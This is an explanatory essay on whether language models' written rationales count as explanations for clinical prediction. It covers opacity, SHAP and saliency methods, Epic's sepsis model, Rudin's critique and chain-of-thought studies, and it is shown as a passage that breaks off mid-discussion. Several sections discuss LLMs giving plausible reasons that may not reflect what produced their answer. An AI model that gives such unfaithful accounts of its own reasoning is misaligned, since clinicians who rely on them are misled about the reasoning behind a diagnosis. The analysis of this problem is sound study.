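# Do Written Rationales from Language Models Count as Explanations in Clinical AI?

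## Clinical models, opacity and kinds of explanation

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate, for example, the probability of a diagnosis or the risk of some event in the coming hours. Doctors have used simple ones for decades. Many newer models have so many inputs and internal settings that nobody can follow how they get from the data to the estimate, and critics argue that medicine should not rely on them. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and produce text one piece at a time. They can offer a diagnosis and also write out reasons for it in ordinary medical prose. Some authors hold that this text, called a rationale, is the explanation the critics found missing. Others reply that it may have little to do with what produced the diagnosis.

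### What goes in and what comes out

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hospitals already use models to predict it on a large scale. The best known comes from Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records. Wong, Currey and colleagues report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that, by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues list the model's inputs in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), including age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medications and procedures. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score between 0 and 100. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of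 sepsis. Each hospital chooses the score above which the software raises an alert.

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. She breathes 24 times a minute. Her systolic blood pressure is 98, her temperature is 38.4 °C, and her blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is 2.6 millimoles per litre. She is awake and lucid. An hour ago, a doctor who was worried by how she looked ordered blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. The hospital's model, also hypothetical but of the same general type as Epic's, gives her a score of 41. This is above the threshold of 35, so it triggers an alert for high risk of sepsis.

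Writers on this subject often call such models "high-dimensional", meaning that they have a great many inputs, each counted as one dimension. *Evaluating the Predictive Potential of an AI-Driven Deep Learning Model* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean sepsis model with a fairly short list of 19 inputs: six vital signs, eleven laboratory results, a coma score and age. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, an overview for clinicians, mentions a 2019 model with 587. The number of inputs matters because they interact. A lactate of 2.6 may matter little when blood pressure is normal and a lot when it is low, and 587 inputs form 171,991 pairs and many more combinations of three. A model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training (weights, cut-off points), are counted separately, and an LLM has billions of them.

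### Two kinds of opacity

A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to its parameters. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adopts a distinction between two ways this can happen, training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts who inspect the model cannot tell how the training data led to its particular parameter values, and inference opacity means that they cannot tell why a given input produced a given output.

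For the woman on the ward, training opacity means that nobody can trace which past patients, in which sequence, gave a blood culture order its current weight in the model. Inference opacity means that nobody can see why the model output 41 for her record. One can occur without the other. For example, a two-parameter model may have an untraceable training history even though anyone can work out its output by hand.

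Hatherley and colleagues put inference opacity down to size: the parameters outnumber what a person can hold in short-term memory. Epic's second version shows how this comes about. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which means that it adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions and each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left over. A person can read any one tree, but the score is the sum of all of them. (Commercial secrecy is a further obstacle, and a different one, since publishing the parameters would remove it.)

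The dispute over rationales is about inference opacity. Nobody reads a paragraph on this woman's risk to learn which past patients shaped the model.

### Readable models and added explanations

The two broad responses to inference opacity are to use models simple enough to understand as they stand, or to apply secondary methods to explain models that are not. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes how "interpretability" is traditionally used for the first and "explainability" for the second.

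An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it computes each output. The quick SOFA score, or qSOFA, is an example from sepsis care. It gives one point for a respiratory rate of at least 22, one for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and one for an altered mental state. *T-FIX* (2025), a study of how LLM explanations compare with experts' criteria, lists a total of two or more as a sign of high risk. The woman scores two, for her breathing and her blood pressure, and anyone can check that score by hand.

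That simplicity can reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared their 19-input neural network with qSOFA in 7,715 patients with pneumonia. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. The network scored 0.870 and qSOFA 0.678. However, three of the five authors work for the company that makes the network, and qSOFA was meant to gauge severity at one moment, not to forecast. A three-item score is also about the crudest kind of interpretable model, so the gap is weak evidence against the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should use carefully built interpretable models instead of black boxes.

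A post hoc explanation leaves the black-box model as it is and adds an account of its output in a separate step, after the output exists. Three methods come up constantly. A saliency map highlights the areas of an image, such as a chest X-ray, that most influenced a neural network's output. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record, runs the black-box model on them all, and fits a simple model that imitates the black box in that patient's neighbourhood. SHAP takes the difference between the model's average output and its output for this patient, and divides that difference among the inputs:

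output = average output + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

Suppose the average score on the ward is 5. A SHAP analysis of the woman's score of 41 might then start at 5 and add 17 for the blood culture order, 8 for her respiratory rate, 6 for her lactate, 3 for her age, and 2 for everything else combined. Such a breakdown only approximates the model's computation, as Hatherley and colleagues concede while defending these methods.

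### Three questions about one alert

The question "Why was she flagged?" is ambiguous. It can mean "What produced this output?", in which case the answer is about the model. In the invented case, the largest part of that answer is that a doctor had already ordered blood cultures.

Something like this seems to have happened with the first version of Epic's model. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested it on 77,582 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they included only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they included only predictions made before clinicians had ordered any test or treatment that pointed to sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University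 of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

The second version performs better. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90 at four health systems for predictions made before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of performance when they cut off the data at the first culture or antibiotic order, but under the same definition of sepsis, cutting them off at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The invented model therefore resembles the older version more than the current one, though more than 100 organizations still used the older version in August 2025.

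A second meaning concerns how the output would change if the patient differed, which one finds by changing the record and running the model again. Suppose that changing the woman's respiratory rate to 16 lowers her score by 12 points to 29, below the threshold. SHAP credited her breathing with only 8 points, but the two results are consistent. In this model, rapid breathing adds more to the score when lactate is also high. SHAP splits the credit for that combination between the two inputs, whereas slowing the breathing removes all of it.

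Some systems present such results to clinicians as sentences. In a pilot study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten doctors rated several types of explanation, including statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". A rerun of the model supports this only as a claim about the model's output, though it is easy to read as a claim about the patient's body. Cancelling the blood cultures, for example, would considerably lower the woman's score without changing how ill she is.

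The doctor at the bedside may instead be asking why they should believe that the woman has sepsis. The evidence is her fever, fast breathing, low blood pressure, raised lactate, and recent bowel operation, which is a likely source of infection. The model's track record in validation, where its accuracy is measured on patients and sites it was not trained on, is also evidence. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged hospital encounters involved sepsis. An alert with that level of accuracy is a reason to examine the woman, but a poor basis for any conclusion without an examination.

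This last answer does not describe how the model arrived at 41. Critics of post hoc methods make the converse point that an account of how a model reached its output does not show that anyone ought to believe the output. Hatherley and colleagues accept that this is true of explanations in general. Which of these questions an explanation in medicine has to answer is disputed.

### Where a rationale comes from

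An LLM uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece (a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. Earlier text can therefore affect later text but not the reverse, so the order in which a rationale and an answer appear matters. Here, *x* is the patient's record, *a* is the answer and *r* is the rationale.

In the first arrangement, the LLM writes the rationale before its answer, generating *r* from *x* and then *a* from *x* and *r* together. Such step-by-step text is called a chain of thought. Users first obtained it by prompting for it; *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical LLMs, describes the later "reasoning" models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. On the ward, the LLM would go through the woman's vital signs and results, weigh infection against the ordinary after-effects of surgery,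 and then write "high risk of sepsis". The chain of thought can influence the answer because the LLM generates the answer partly from it. Whether it does so in a given case is an empirical question, and Atakishiyev and colleagues consider it unclear whether the output matches the reasoning shown to the user. *Critique of impure reason* is more confident, and treats insight into a medical LLM's reasoning behaviour as equivalent to explainable AI. For a written chain of thought, that is true only if the text accurately reflects the LLM's computation.

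In the second arrangement, the LLM first generates its answer *a* from *x*, then its rationale *r* from *x* and *a*. A doctor who reads "high risk of sepsis" and types "why?" gets this kind of rationale. It cannot have influenced the answer, which was already complete. It may still be accurate, because the same network produced both from the same record, but the procedure does not ensure this. Rationales in either order are self-explanations, since the same LLM gives the answer and the reasons.

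In the third arrangement, the LLM writes about another model's output. The sepsis model computes a score *s* from *x*, and the LLM then generates *r* from *x* and *s*. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this with a gradient-boosted model that predicts death in intensive care. They gave a small LLM the data from each patient's first 24 hours and the predicted probability of death, and asked for an explanation. They checked 14 of the explanations against the three inputs that SHAP ranked highest for each patient. Half mentioned none of the three. The average overlap between the inputs mentioned and SHAP's top three (shared items divided by all distinct items) was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. An automated score for clinical plausibility averaged 0.67.

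A four-step version that included a check against clinical guidelines raised the score for use of guidelines from 0.14 to 0.76. Plausibility rose slightly, to 0.70, and overlap with SHAP fell to 0.08. These figures are rough because they come from 14 cases and one small LLM. Still, low overlap is unsurprising, since the LLM had no access to the workings of the model it was writing about. It had the patient's data and a number, which were enough only for a sensible account of why such a patient might die.

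In *NEURON* (2026), a system for intensive care, the LLM also receives the inputs that SHAP ranks highest, the patient's values, clinical reference material and notes from the stay. Its prompt forbids any mention of SHAP, coefficients or internal mechanics, so that the result reads as a clinical narrative. As an account of the predictive model's computation, this narrative can be no more accurate than the SHAP values.

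### Faithful, plausible, justified

Suppose the alert on the ward comes with this rationale: "High risk of sepsis. Rapid breathing, low blood pressure and a raised lactate two days after bowel surgery suggest infection with impaired circulation." Most doctors would find this convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing systems in general, calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a later paper by the same researchers, adds that plausibility in this sense does not depend on whether the model was right.

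The ward rationale is plausible but not very faithful, because it leaves out the blood culture order, which raised the score more than anything else. A faithful rationale would have begun, "The score is high mainly because someone has ordered blood cultures." The doctor who ordered them would find that useless as a reason to suspect sepsis, but it would help her a good deal to judge how much notice to take of the alert.

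Third, a justification gives reasons for believing that an output is right, whatever process produced it. The ward rationale does this well because a fast respiratory rate, low blood pressure and a lactate above 2 are sound grounds for suspecting sepsis. But a rationale can be plausible without justifying the output. If this one had instead cited a shadow on a chest X-ray that nobody had taken, it would have justified nothing, yet a hurried reader might have found it just as convincing.

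Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A reader's approval measures plausibility. They are wary of text produced after the decision by a component trained on human-written explanations, since it comes with no guarantee of faithfulness. Their worst case is a judge mistaking a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also consider a model's inherent interpretability only a claim until someone has tested it.

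They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so no such explanation would meet a strict standard. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a recent paper on what counts as explaining a neural network, adopts this proposal. The rationale for the woman on the ward names her respiratory rate and lactate, which by the SHAP figures account for 14 of the 36 points separating her score from the average. It omits the culture order, which accounts for 17.

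## The case against opaque models in medicine

Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and doctors have all written against black-box models in medicine, and they want different things. Most of their reasoning still fits into one argument:

1. Nobody can follow how a model with very many interacting inputs gets from a patient's data to its output.
2. Clinicians must be able to check, contest and answer for whatever they act on.
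3. Post hoc explanations do not give them that ability.
4. Therefore such models should not guide care.

The argument has two gaps. It assumes that doctors must follow a model's reasoning to check its output, but they check many outputs in other ways, such as by having the laboratory repeat a surprising potassium test. It also leaves out what a hospital would use instead, and some patients will be worse off if that is a less accurate model or no model. Each of the main replies to the critics is based on one of these gaps.

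### Why the number of inputs matters

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a complete five-item model of the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Prior arrests add up to three points, an age of 18 to 24 at release adds one, and an age of 40 or over takes one away. The risks printed beside the scores fit a single formula:

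risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A score of 1 means a risk of 50.0%, and a score of 2 means 73.1%. An algorithm chose the items and points from data, but anyone can recompute the result by hand. Doctors have built hundreds of scoring systems like this one for their own use.

Five yes-or-no items allow at most 32 combinations of answers, so a sheet of paper could list the model's output for every possible person. With 1,000 items, there are about 10^301 combinations. Those items also form 499,500 pairs, and the two items in any pair may interact. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each pair would need about 35 working weeks of 40 hours, and would then have 166,167,000 groups of three to check. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

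The number of inputs is only a rough guide to opacity, however. A patient person could read every line of a model that adds up 1,000 weighted inputs. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, needs more than 130 factors, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The Korean sepsis network described by Lee and colleagues has only 19 inputs, but nobody can follow how it combines them. The difficulty comes mostly from interactions between inputs. Opacity is also a matter of degree. Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that even a decision tree becomes hard to grasp as a whole once it has enough branches. With that qualification, premise 1 is common ground, and none of the replies below depends on denying that large neural networks are opaque.

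Long lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. Rudin calculates that if 1% of the entries in COMPAS surveys are wrong, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. With exactly 130 independent entries, 73% of surveys would contain one, compared with 5% for a five-item score. Hospital software that reads the electronic record avoids retyping, but any mistakes already in the record still enter the model.

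### What a clinician needs to be able to do

Suppose the doctor who ordered blood cultures for the woman on the ward now sees the alert, with its score of 41. The doctor was already worried, and her order added 17 of those points. If she treats the alert as independent confirmation, she counts her own suspicion twice.

Rudin argues that people who use a risk score usually know things that are not in the database, and that with a black box they cannot tell how much this knowledge should change the estimate or whether the model already includes it. Her example is again COMPAS, which leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but she suspects that many do not know it is missing. Doctors who use qSOFA do not have this problem, because they can see that the score has three items and that a culture order is not one of them.

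Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue for transparency on the basis of what it does for the doctor. They use "critical engagement" to mean assessing the reasons behind a recommendation and then keeping or changing one's own judgment in light of them. In one of their examples, a doctor favours treatment X and a transparent model recommends Y. She sees that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, looks into it, and learns of a genetic predisposition she had overlooked. In another example, the model is a black box with a better record than hers. If she stays with X, she knowingly chooses the treatment less likely to be right. If she switches to Y, she abandons her own judgment without finding out what was wrong with it, and she can say little to justify the decision if asked later.

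Suppose that on a yes-or-no question a doctor is right 85% of the time and a model 95%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree about 18.5% of patients, and the model will be right in 77% of those disagreements. If the doctor always defers to the model, she will be right 95% of the time. If the model's reasons always allowed her to work out which of them was wrong, she would be right 99.25% of the time, because she would err only when both did. But if the reasons were no help and she sided with the model in a random half of the disagreements, she would be right only 90% of the time. Compared with always deferring, seeing reasons can therefore improve her decisions or make them worse, depending on whether the reasons help her tell good recommendations from bad ones.

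Lim and colleagues make a weaker claim than premise 2. They argue that critical engagement is a reason to prefer transparent models, but that other considerations, such as higher accuracy, can outweigh it. They explicitly deny having shown that transparency is necessary. They also expect critical engagement to matter less in emergencies, when there may be no time to consider a model's reasons. Their argument supports choosing the transparent model when the two are otherwise equal, which is much weaker than the conclusion in step 4.

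### Why added explanations may not help

Rudin first argues that post hoc explanations are either redundant or unreliable. If an explanation matched the black box's computation in every case, it would amount to the same model, and the hospital could use it instead. If it matches for only some patients, say 90%, it is wrong for the rest, and the doctor cannot tell which patients those are.

This proves only that such explanations are imperfect. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, any account shorter than the model loses something, and the useful question is how much. Rudin's other point is more damaging. An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly and still cite the wrong inputs. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin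 replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a simple model could use race to approximate the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

The same could happen on the ward. A stand-in built from temperature and lactate might predict the sepsis alerts very well, because doctors order cultures for feverish patients with raised lactate. It would agree with the real model about nearly every patient but leave out the culture order, the input that matters most. Rudin suggests calling such stand-ins "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

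Saliency maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not how the network uses them. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. A radiologist who saw only the map for the correct answer could not know that the map for a wrong answer was just as persuasive.

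In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues, who work in philosophy, law and business, call this problem "ersatz understanding": readers are given reasons that may not be the model's actual ones, and falsely believe they understand it. They attribute this to how the methods work, since the algorithm that produces the explanation learns from the black box's predictions and not from the original patient data. They add that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and that if a patient is harmed and the device contains several black boxes, investigators have to piece together several approximations, which may hide the source of the mistake. They think an explanation can leave clinicians worse off than having none, because a simple story tends to make people overconfident.

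Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, likewise think current methods are unlikely to bring trust, transparency or less bias to decisions about individual patients. The methods do better when someone looks at many cases together. For example, one neural network for chest X-rays relied partly on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. Even Rudin, who criticizes post hoc explanations, says one would have revealed this. Grote gives similar examples of several networks that based Covid-19 diagnoses on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders.

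A developer can review a thousand heatmaps and notice that they repeatedly highlight the same corner, while a doctor treating a patient has only that patient's heatmap. Premise 3 is therefore fairly well supported for doctors at the bedside, although Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations in that setting too. It is much weaker for the people who build and audit models.

### Bans, trials and validation

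Rudin, Babic and colleagues, and Ghassemi and colleagues all reject post hoc explanations as a general remedy for opacity. Only Rudin goes on to recommend replacing black boxes across high-stakes decisions, and her proposed rule would ban them for certain of these decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a milder rule that would require organizations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) more bluntly rules out black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and doubts that they ever are.

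Babic and colleagues accept black boxes for much of diagnosis and treatment. They give the example of a neural network that detects more than 15 types of abnormal heart rhythm, and say that if a black box is more accurate in such cases, its accuracy matters more than understanding how it works. They want regulators to put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, to find out how a device performs when its intended users operate it. When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared most medical AI devices as substantially equivalent to something already on the market, usually without any trial.

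They make an exception for rationing. If a model's estimate of kidney damage decides who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, so that the rules are clear in advance.

Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, both internal (on data from the same source as the training data) and external (on data from elsewhere). They warn against making explainability a condition for clinical use. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of her 2020 talk, Ghassemi also proposes auditing models aggressively for bias and telling doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population it was trained on.

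In the same talk, she cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula. This is also awkward for Rudin, because interpretable models provide a visible formula, and people who can see it may still not check it, or may check it badly.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can likewise use medical AI before anyone understands how it works. According to Grote, London reasons that medicine and deep learning both produce powerful tools long before anyone understands the causes involved, and that causal explanations given in the meantime are often misleading. On this view, hospitals should judge a model as they would a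 drug, preferably by a randomized trial, in which chance decides who receives the intervention, and accept the model's opacity if it passes.

London disputes premise 2, specifically the assumption that clinicians must understand a model to use it responsibly. He can still grant that nobody can understand these models and that post hoc explanations do not help. Babic and colleagues make a similar comparison. They write that many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug but have good grounds to trust it because the FDA has approved it and other experts have examined it.

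Grote has three objections. The first is that results for models carry over less reliably than results for drugs, since a model's accuracy can drop when it moves to another hospital in the same city. He cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had beaten expert ophthalmologists in development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting left many of the photographs ungradable. This difference between models and drugs is real, but it mainly supports validating a model at every site, and again when equipment or patients change. Readable models need that too, although Grote considers deep learning especially vulnerable because it uses so many inputs.

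He also objects that good average performance does not guarantee a correct output for an individual patient, which is true but, as he notes, also true of drugs. His remaining objection, the hardest to answer, is that a doctor who has only the model's track record to go on can do little except defer to it, and then cannot discuss the reasons for a decision with the patient.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows both the power and the limits of validation. Kamran and colleagues exposed its weakness without examining its inner workings, by excluding every prediction made after clinicians had begun to act. But the accuracy figure for all predictions together would have reassured a hospital. Before anyone could design the stricter test, they had to suspect that the model was picking up clinicians' orders, and a list of its most influential inputs is one obvious source of such a suspicion.

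How far premise 2 holds depends on whether the clinician has another way to check the output. On the ward she can examine the woman, repeat the lactate and wait for the cultures, so she needs to know how often alerts are right but not how the model computed this one. Grote describes a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, and counts it among the models that far outperform clinicians. A doctor who doubts its forecast cannot confirm it by looking at the patient today, so a track record may be the best evidence available. For the dialysis machines, even a perfect record of prediction would not be enough, because accuracy doesn't show whether the rule for sharing them out is fair.

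### What simplicity costs

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organizers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, yet interpretable models performed just as well and one won a prize. A three-rule model that uses only age, sex and prior offences is about as accurate as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions.

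She also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that fit it about equally well, which she calls the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Finding that model can be hard. Her algorithms look for the one that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of terms

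where λ is the price of an extra term. With λ = 0.01, the model gains a term only if that term reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

These arguments apply best to what Rudin calls structured data with meaningful features, such as ages, counts and laboratory values. Sepsis prediction largely uses such data. A fair test of a black-box sepsis model would compare it with the best short score that an algorithm can build from the same inputs, which is a harder baseline to beat than qSOFA.

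Grote shares Rudin's preference for interpretable models but doubts that very simple ones are feasible across medicine. The studies in which AI first matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning, and he thinks regression models and decision trees are unlikely to replace deep learning. He favours hybrids, and his main example is a mammography network from Rudin's group. It compares parts of a new image with typical examples it has learned and bases its estimate on the similarities. Radiologists achieved an AUROC of 0.91, and the network scored about seven points lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, the network loses compared with an unconstrained one. He also admits that such designs blur the line between built-in explanations and those added afterwards.

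Rejecting opaque models may now mean giving up more diagnostic accuracy than before. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several LLM agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that it was right in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. According to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, and the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

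The physicians worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, so the gap overstates what a major hospital would lose by doing without the system. It may be more accurate for a clinic with no specialist within reach. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Babic and colleagues would give that kind of evidence more weight than any explanation.

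Even so, these results make a general ban hard to defend. A scoring system needs a fixed question and a fixed list of inputs. Open-ended diagnosis has neither, because the answer may be any of thousands of diseases and the decisive clue may be one remark in the patient's history. No known interpretable model does this work comparably well. Rudin's rule forbids a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so it would allow MAI-DxO. In 2018 she said she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but open-ended diagnosis is now a strong candidate. Her rule still matters for sepsis scores and similar tools, and sellers could reasonably be required to show that no short scoring system does as well.

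### When the explainer is a language model

The critics developed premise 3 with heatmaps and simple stand-in models in mind, but part of their case also holds for LLM rationales. A paragraph cannot reproduce a computation with billions of parameters, so Rudin's dilemma applies, and a rationale written after the answer may well give reasons other than the actual ones. A chain of thought is a harder case because it can influence the answer.

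Lim and colleagues compare an LLM that justifies another model's recommendations to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. He can make a convincing case for almost anything, so his speeches give a patient no reason to trust her. Similarly, if the LLM defends right and wrong recommendations equally convincingly, reading its defence should not change a clinician's estimate of the probability that a recommendation is right. The defence is evidence only if right recommendations tend to get more convincing defences than wrong ones.

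They go on to imagine a more useful LLM, one that reasons soundly and points out when the first model has probably made a mistake. They agree that it could be very valuable, but ask why, if it were also highly accurate, it shouldn't make the recommendation itself. Systems like MAI-DxO now do so. There is then no separate model whose workings the LLM can't see, but it remains unclear whether the LLM's stated reasons are the ones that produced its own diagnosis.

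## The case for accepting written rationales as explanations

Some researchers think an LLM's written reasons resolve the objections to opaque models, either fully or well enough for clinical use. They disagree about why. Some see a chain of thought as a readable record of how the LLM reached its diagnosis. Others accept that the record may be partly inaccurate, as long as doctors can check the stated reasons and dispute them. Still others have a separate model make the prediction and use the LLM only to describe how that model works.

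### The chain of thought as a record

In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could reason in the ways doctors learn to. Their test set was 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam that ask for a diagnosis, with the multiple-choice options removed. One prompt asked for a step-by-step deduction. Four others asked for styles of clinical reasoning: narrowing down a list of possible diagnoses, matching symptoms to diseases, working from physiology, or updating a probability as findings come in.

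Each prompt included two worked examples. In one, an 80-year-old woman becomes short of breath after hip surgery and has tiny red spots on her chest. The probability-updating version starts with a 0.05% chance of fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow blocks small blood vessels. It raises the chance to 5% because of the spots, then to 10% because of her altered mental state, and then to 60% because of the recent surgery.

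GPT-4 answered 76% of the questions correctly with the plain step-by-step prompt and between 72% and 78% with the clinical ones, and no difference was statistically significant. On 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it scored 38% with the plain prompt and 34% when it had to narrow down a list of possible diagnoses. GPT-3.5 did worse with three of the four clinical prompts than with the plain one.

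Savage and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can explore qualitative relationships between its inputs and outputs. They argue that a rationale in a familiar clinical form allows this and helps the doctor judge whether the answer is right. In 100 of GPT-4's rationales, they found false logic in 65% of those for wrong answers but only 18% of those for right ones.

A doctor can use that difference. If the same rates hold wherever GPT-4 is right 78% of the time, a doctor who finds no false logic in a rationale can raise her estimate that the diagnosis is correct from 78% to 89%, and one who finds some should lower it to about 50%. So these rationales count as evidence, unlike the speeches of Lim and colleagues' hired rhetorician. The check gives less assurance on hard cases. If GPT-4 is right only 38% of the time and the error rates are the same, a rationale with no false logic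 raises the estimate only to 59%. These figures assume that the doctor spots errors as well as the study's reviewers did.

The check would work even if GPT-4 had chosen its diagnosis first and written the reasoning afterwards, which Savage and colleagues acknowledge is possible. They were struck that clinical reasoning did not improve GPT-4's accuracy, since they would expect it to improve a doctor's, and they suggest three possible reasons. GPT-4 may work in a fundamentally different way from people, it may be explaining its answers post hoc in whatever format the prompt requests, or the exam questions may have left no room for improvement. Their results do not show which reason is right. Nor do they show that GPT-4 gave the same answers under different prompts, because it could have answered different questions correctly and still had similar accuracy.

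GPT-3.5's results give slightly more support to the idea that the written steps matter. It answered 46% of questions correctly with the plain step-by-step prompt and 31% with a prompt that had no chain of thought. But the latter prompt also lacked the worked examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

*Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison, although on artificial problems. Five LLMs had to classify cases according to a decision tree and explain each classification. Without written reasoning, their answers were right about half the time and matched their explanations only 44% to 58% of the time. When they wrote out their reasoning first and based both the answer and the explanation on it, accuracy rose to between 72% and 88%, and agreement rose to at least 99.5%, so even wrong answers almost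 always matched their explanations.

A chain of thought can be part of how an LLM gets its answer, at least when the LLM does badly without one. But diagnosis may often not require one. An LLM trained on thousands of textbook descriptions of fat embolism may not need written steps to name it, and any steps it does write may have little effect on its answer.

### Reasons a doctor can contest

In *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Zohny (2025) accepts that LLMs lack what he calls mechanistic transparency, meaning insight into their architecture, training and internal processing. But he argues that they can have "reasoning transparency", the ability to set out in ordinary language the steps, justifications and considerations behind an output. Even if this account is partly post hoc, as a person's account of their own thinking may be, he thinks it is valuable because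 clinicians can examine, contest or adapt the conclusion.

His main example is AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an experimental Google system for medical consultations over several visits. One LLM-based agent talks to the patient and gathers information. A second analyses the case and writes a care plan, setting out the concerns, factors and options it considered. It also cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. In a case of suspected pheochromocytoma, a tumour of the adrenal gland, AMIE cited a guideline from NICE, which issues guidance for England's health service, and a page from *BMJ Best Practice*. A doctor can open both to check whether they support the plan.

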